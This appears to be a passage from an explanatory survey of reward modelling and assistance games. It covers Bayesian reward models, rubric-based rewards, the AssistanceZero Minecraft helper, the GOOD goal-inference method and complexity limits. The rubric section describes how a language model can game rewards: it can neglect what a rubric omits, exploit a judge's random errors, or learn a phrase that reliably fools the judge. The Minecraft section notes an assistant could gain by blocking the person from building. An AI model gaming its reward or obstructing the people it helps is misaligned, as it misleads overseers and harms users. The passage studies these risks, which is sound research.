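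Taking the minimum score helps against a large error that only one reward model makes. If four models score an answer at 1 and a fifth scores it at 1,000,000, the average is about 200,000 but the minimum is 1. Taking the minimum doesn't help against errors that the models share, which are as likely among reward models as among a value learner's candidates. If all five models give higher scores to longer answers, the minimum will also be higher for longer answers. Training and running several large networks also takes a lot of compute.

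Duan and colleagues propose a Bayesian reward model that needs only one large network. The network describes each answer by a list of nonnegative factors $\theta$, and a second list $\Phi$, shared across all answers, gives the weight of each factor. The reward is $\theta\cdot\Phi$. The model keeps a probability distribution over both lists, with priors that favour a few active factors and push the rest towards zero. It therefore has many features available but gives one much weight only when there is evidence for it, as in the robot experiments with masked features.

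They compared it with a standard reward model and an ensemble, all based on the small language model Gemma 2B. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method preferred the better answer, on RewardBench and on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH).

| Method | RewardBench, 40,000 training pairs | RewardBench, 400,000 | HHH, 40,000 | HHH, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
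| Single reward model | 64.5 | 68.2 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| Ensemble | 65.2 | 67.0 | 72.2 | 76.8 |
| Bayesian reward model | 72.5 | 73.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 |

The ensemble improved accuracy only slightly and sometimes reduced it. Ensembles are mainly meant to prevent over-optimisation, so accuracy alone doesn't fully test them. With a newer base model and 400,000 pairs, the Bayesian model's lead over the single model on RewardBench shrank from 5 points to 2.

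The Bayesian model's scores were also less correlated with length. On pairs where the worse answer was longer and better formatted, the correlation was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for the standard model. In a best-of-n test, the standard model showed over-optimisation as divergence increased, while the Bayesian model's scores stayed consistent with the gold reward.

It is less clear that uncertainty caused these improvements. A distribution over rewards makes the language model cautious only if the training also penalises uncertainty, as with any agent that acts on its mean reward. The preference for few factors changes the mean reward itself and could explain much of the benefit. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers, preferring the language model trained with the Bayesian reward 51% of the time and the original model 31% of the time. This comparison shows that the training helped, but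 not that it helped more than training with a standard reward model would have.

### Restricting the reward with written rules

Developers can also make the space much smaller on purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work that uses *rubrics*, which are written rules or checklists, as rewards. Suppose a rubric for medical answers has ten yes-or-no items, such as whether the answer mentions side effects, and another language model awards one point for each item the answer meets. The score then depends on ten features and always lies between 0 and 10, so no answer can receive an enormous score. People can also read the rubric and argue about it, which is hard to do with billions of parameters.

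Much of *Nemotron-Cascade* relies on rewards that are narrow in this way. The developers kept mathematics out of RLHF because they trusted automatic checks more than the learned reward model. In an early experiment, including mathematical prompts lowered the score on a mathematics competition by 2%. For programming problems, they gave a reward of 1 to code that passed every test and 0 to anything else. Training with this reward raised three models' scores on a recent set of programming problems by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points.

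The reward used to train models on software repairs was closer to a rubric. The system asked a language model whether a proposed repair was equivalent in meaning to a known correct one, and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. A few fixed rules took precedence: a repair identical to the correct one earned 1, code that the system could not parse earned −1, and code that left the original unchanged earned 0. The share of real software problems solved rose from 33.3% to 38.5% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 39.6% to 43.1% for one with 14 billion. These gains show that a narrow reward can work well when developers have a correct answer to compare with, which they often lack for open-ended questions.

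A language model can get a high score from a rubric without giving a good answer. The simplest way is to neglect whatever the rubric leaves out. A medical answer could satisfy every item on a ten-item rubric and still recommend a dangerous dose, if no item concerns doses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes applies here, since a short rubric leaves out many of the attributes that make an answer good.

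Another way is to exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose an answer satisfies seven of the ten items, and the judge wrongly passes each of the other three 5% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes all three is 1 in 8,000. If the system generates 8,192 such answers and picks the one with the highest score, there is a 64% chance that the chosen answer has a perfect but undeserved score. Mistakes can also be systematic. If a certain phrase reliably misleads the judge, training can teach the language model to use it every time. Tests for code have the same weakness, and *Nemotron-Cascade* removed programming problems whose tests covered too few unusual cases.

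Rules can also interact badly with the training method. *Nemotron-Cascade* tried two ways to stop its models from switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. In programming, a penalty of −1 for switching made the models worse at writing code, but giving such answers 0 did not. This is probably because the training method compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Suppose four answers are wrong but keep to one language, and four switch languages. With the penalty, the first four score 0 and the others −1, so the wrong answers are above average and the model learns to produce more of them. If all eight score 0, the model learns nothing from the group.

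## Assistants with very many possible goals: Minecraft houses and open dialogue

Most of the value learners described so far choose among a few candidate rewards or weight a short list of features. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that faces more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier work on assistance games had fewer than 20. The assistant helps a person build a house in a simulated version of Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan.

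The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. On every turn the person and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The goal specifies the block type for every cell. Both players receive the same reward, equal to the number of steps their actions bring the world closer to the goal. A correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one generally earns −1.

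The goals come from CraftAssist, a collection of houses that people built when researchers asked them to make any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger ones to fit the grid and kept separate houses for training and testing. The assistant can give some kinds of help while knowing little about the house, such as digging out the foundation once the person has marked the outline. Adding the final decorations requires much more specific knowledge.

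### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built almost nothing

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan, but the standard version contributed 0.0% of the house when the plan was hidden.

An untrained assistant nearly always places blocks wrongly, so early in training the assistant learned mainly that building loses reward, and it came to build little or nothing. It could have done better by inferring the plan from the person's actions, but it would have had to learn to infer the plan and to act on it at the same time, from a very noisy signal. The signal was noisy because the shared reward also depends on what the person does, and because even a sensible guess about the next block is sometimes wrong.

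The cautious robot in Lavaland also ended up doing nothing, but because it considered only the worst case. PPO maximises average reward, and it did nothing because it never learned to predict the plan well enough for building to increase that reward.

Several changes raised the assistant's contribution to 7.2%, including removing the network's memory, adding an incentive to choose the right type of block, and rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this last change could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself. Training the PPO network to also predict the plan lowered the contribution to 2.8%.

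### Predicting the plan, then searching

The method that worked is an extension of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero has to know what each move leads to and what it is worth. In the building game, the next situation depends on the person and the reward depends on the hidden plan, so the network learns to predict both:

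1. From everything that has happened so far, the network estimates the probability of each type of block in each cell of the finished house. It also predicts the person's next action.
2. The search tries out an action $a^R$ for the assistant and draws a likely action $a^H$ for the person.
3. It scores the two actions by their average reward over the possible plans $\theta$,
$$\hat R = \sum_\theta \hat p(\theta \mid h')\,R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta),$$
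where $s$ is the current state of the world and $h'$ is the history including the two actions.
4. It continues from the resulting situation with fresh predictions, and in the end favours the actions that led to the highest totals.

After each batch of games, the researchers train the network's predictions on the actual plans and on what the person did, so the network learns about houses from every game, even one in which the assistant earned nothing.

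The score in step 3 is the posterior mean reward. The assistant can calculate it for $10^{400}$ plans because the reward is a sum over cells. Whether to put a stone block in a cell depends only on what belongs in that cell, so 11,000 probabilities, ten for each of the 1,100 cells, are enough to score every plan. This shortcut would fail if, say, a roof had value only when all four walls were finished.

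The network accounts for the connections between cells by revising many predictions at once. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and broke the others.

### How much the assistant helped

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants in 1,000 games with unfamiliar houses and a simulated person, a network trained to imitate recordings of real players.

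| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person did less work and the pair finished more of the house. The person's actions per percentage point completed fell from 2.8 to 2.0. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the assistant's advantage does not come from extra computation during the game. But a version without memory contributed nothing, because the assistant has to infer the plan from what the person has already done.

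The assistant's performance also depended heavily on the model of the person used to train it. The researchers compared eight such models, including one trained to approximate the noisily rational human. That model finished 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%, and it predicted people's actions far less accurately than models trained on recordings of them. Assistants trained with it, or with a similar model that plans even better, did worst overall. The best assistants were trained with models that imitate the recordings but also plan ahead.

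Sixteen people then each built a house from the test set five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. Several were impressed by how well AssistanceZero learned from corrections.

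### What the number of goals shows

The $10^{400}$ possible goals are arrangements of blocks, and hardly any of them look like a house. If the assistant gave every arrangement the same probability, a block placed by the person would reveal nothing about any other cell. The assistant would have a one in ten chance of choosing the right type for an empty cell, so it could not expect to gain by placing anything. Singling out one arrangement takes about 1,330 bits, and the person would in effect have to supply them by building the house.

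The assistant is useful because its belief is concentrated on arrangements that resemble the training houses. The set of possible goals is vast, but the prior makes most of them very unlikely. It excludes none of them, since the network gives every type of block at least a tiny probability in every cell. Someone who wanted a very odd house could still get it, but would probably have to make many corrections first.

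The prior can also become too narrow during training. The part of the network that predicts the plan tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions. Without this penalty, the share of the house built by the assistant fell from 25% to 18%.

The game is broad in only one of the three senses distinguished at the start. It has $10^{400}$ candidate goals, but an action by the assistant is worth between −1 and 1 under all of them, so there are no tail hypotheses. The features are also fixed, because only the blocks count. Some people enjoy building and would rather place the blocks themselves, but none of the goals includes this preference. The researchers gave participants a plan to follow, so the study could not reveal such preferences.

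The researchers also didn't vary the number of goals. Their results show that an assistant can cope with a huge set if the prior is good, but not whether a smaller set would have made it more or less helpful. One could find out by training assistants on sets that also include bridges, statues and random heaps, then testing them all on the same houses.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. Developers would collect a large set of tasks described in words, then use one language model to play a person who wants help with a task and another to judge whether the assistant completed it. The assistant's expectations about what people want would again depend on which tasks the developers collected.

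### Goals that nobody lists in advance

Unlike a grid of blocks, people's everyday wishes have no fixed format, and they can be worded in far too many ways for a program to consider each one. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a game in which the person has an unknown number of goals that can change during the conversation. Someone may start with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for 12 people and add that it must not contain dairy.

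The reward in their model is the number of current goals that the agent has satisfied, so every goal counts equally. Suppose someone with a nut allergy wants a cake with lemon, a light texture, frosting and no nuts. A cake with almonds that meets the other three goals scores 3, while a nut-free cake that is light but has neither lemon nor frosting scores 2. The allergy should outweigh the frosting, but a list of goals in words does not include their relative importance unless someone adds it.

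Ma and colleagues' method, called GOOD, keeps a short collection of candidate goal lists and uses a language model to manage it:

- *Proposing.* After each round of conversation, the model writes a few new lists that might describe what the person wants, with up to eight goals each.
- *Removing.* The model is also asked which lists have become irrelevant, unreasonable or unsafe, and the program deletes them.
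- *Ranking.* The model compares pairs of lists and decides which fits the conversation better. It can also judge both likely or both unlikely.

The program turns the comparisons into an estimated win rate. A clear win adds 2 points to a list's wins $W$, a clear loss adds 2 to its losses $L$, and a tie adds 1 to one or the other. The estimate is

$$\frac{W+1}{W+L+2}.$$

The agent acts on a list only if this estimate is at least 0.85 and precise enough. Three clear wins and no losses are enough, but a list with one clear loss needs eight wins. A simpler version of GOOD skips this calculation and asks the model to pick the most likely list.

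A high win rate means that the list usually beats the others, but the others may all be wrong, so we can't conclude that the person probably wants what is on the list.

### Noticing that the right goal is missing

GOOD always keeps one placeholder that stands for "something else". An earlier version of the method, described in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), shows how this works in terms of Bayes' rule. It estimates how likely a remark is under a given goal by having a language model play a person with that goal and looking up the probability the model gives to the remark. For the placeholder, the model plays a person with no particular goal.

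Suppose the agent is considering cocoa and noodles, and the person asks for something refreshing. The model might give this remark a probability of 0.002 if the person wants cocoa, 0.001 if they want noodles, and 0.005 under a placeholder hypothesis that states no goal. With only the first two hypotheses, equally likely at the start, the agent would be 67% sure of cocoa. With the placeholder as a third equally likely hypothesis, cocoa gets 25% and the placeholder 62.5%, so the agent asks the model for new goals.

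This resembles the robot arm's check for pushes that none of its features explains, and it has the same weakness. If someone talks only about lemon cake, the goal "lemon cake" explains every remark, and the agent gets no sign that a nut allergy is missing from the list. It then has to think to ask about allergies. But once a new goal is on the list, GOOD compares it with the others using the whole conversation, so earlier remarks still count as evidence for it.

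### Results in shopping, robotics and coding

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD with simulated users, each a language model playing a character. One character is a busy marketing manager who wants a lemon cake and can't eat nuts. The comparison agent saw the whole conversation but did not track goals. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the groceries the agent bought or the actions a simulated household robot took. Human raters judged a subset of the results.

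| Task and judge | Whole conversation only | GOOD, pairwise ranking | GOOD, model picks one list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, language model | 75.5 | 80.4 | 84.1 |
| Shopping, human raters | 65.1 | 74.8 | 76.8 |
| Household robot, language model | 31.5 | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| Household robot, human raters | 43.8 | 63.5 | 61.9 |

The difference was largest for the household robot, where the comparison agent often got stuck in long conversations and repeated useless actions. With a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, the simpler version of GOOD lost its advantage in shopping (both scored 78.3), but the version with pairwise ranking kept a lead of about 4 points.

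A 2026 revision added coding tasks. Ten simulated users wanted Python functions, and some of them also had extra preferences, such as a comment on every line. Another five wanted existing software repaired but described the repairs only vaguely. Across the tasks, the GOOD agents usually needed more rounds of conversation than the comparison agents, which made them slower and more expensive.

These experiments suggest that writing down possible goals helps an agent act on a conversation. They don't compare an open list with a fixed one, because the comparison agent had no list. Ma and colleagues do not claim that GOOD is optimal or that its beliefs converge on the right goal.

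With GOOD, the language model chooses the candidate goals instead of the designer. It proposes goals, deletes them and judges the evidence for them, so a mistaken expectation about people can affect all three steps. For instance, a model that considers allergies only when someone mentions them will neither propose "no nuts" as a goal nor ask about it.

More evidence may not correct such expectations. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models infer goals in standard planning problems. Some models improved as they received more evidence, but others kept relying on prior knowledge of the world however much they received. If GOOD used a model of the second kind, a longer conversation might do little to help someone with unusual wishes.

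### What efficient algorithms can guarantee

The best way to help is also hard to compute, even if the right goal is on the list. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues studied helpers that can see a person's actions but not their goal. They proved that choosing the helper's best actions is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

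An assistant that comes close to the best may be good enough, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) works out how close an efficient algorithm can get. In each round of the game, a person has one of $N$ preferences and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference and responds with an action of its own, and both receive the same reward. The algorithm is compared with the best fixed pair of rules, one for how the person acts on each preference and one for how the assistant responds to each action. Searching through all the pairs is impractical, since even ten preferences and five actions for each player give about 30 billion of them.

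They prove that unless RP = NP, no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee more than $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the best achievable reward. An algorithm is efficient here if its computing time per round and the number of rounds it needs grow at most polynomially with the size of the game. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and RP contains those that a computer can solve quickly using random choices, with a limited kind of error. Almost all experts believe that the two differ.

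As an example of a hard case, suppose a kitchen robot can cook 1,000 dinners, and each dinner would suit some of a person's many possible moods. The person has a remote control with ten buttons, and the robot must assign one dinner to each button so that as many moods as possible have a suitable button. This is the *maximum coverage* problem, and computer scientists already knew that guaranteeing more than about 63% of the best possible coverage is intractable.

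A simple approach is to keep adding the dinner that satisfies the most moods not yet covered. If ten dinners could satisfy every mood, each addition covers at least a tenth of the moods that remain. After ten additions, at most $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the moods are uncovered. With more buttons, this limit approaches $1/e$, or about 37%, which gives the 63% figure for the moods covered.

The theorem rules out a fast, general-purpose method that gets more than 63% in every such game. Assistants may still do better in practice, because many games are easier than the worst ones. The dinner problem, for example, is hard only because there are fewer buttons than moods. If every mood had its own button and pressing it carried no penalty, the robot could cook the best dinner for that mood. Richer communication can therefore make a large set of goals easier to handle.

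Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that reach the 63% in the long run. Both the person and the assistant must follow a prescribed learning rule, and their actions must not affect the sequence of preferences. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, the pair may never do as well as the best fixed rules. With three preferences and two signals, those rules would succeed at least two thirds of the time, but the adversary can hold the learners to one half. An assistant's behaviour may well change what real people want, even though they are not adversaries.

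These algorithms take longer to run as the number of preferences grows, so they would be useless for the Minecraft game. Spending a billionth of a second on each of $10^{400}$ plans would take $10^{391}$ seconds. AssistanceZero avoids this by predicting the house cell by cell, but it has no comparable guarantee.
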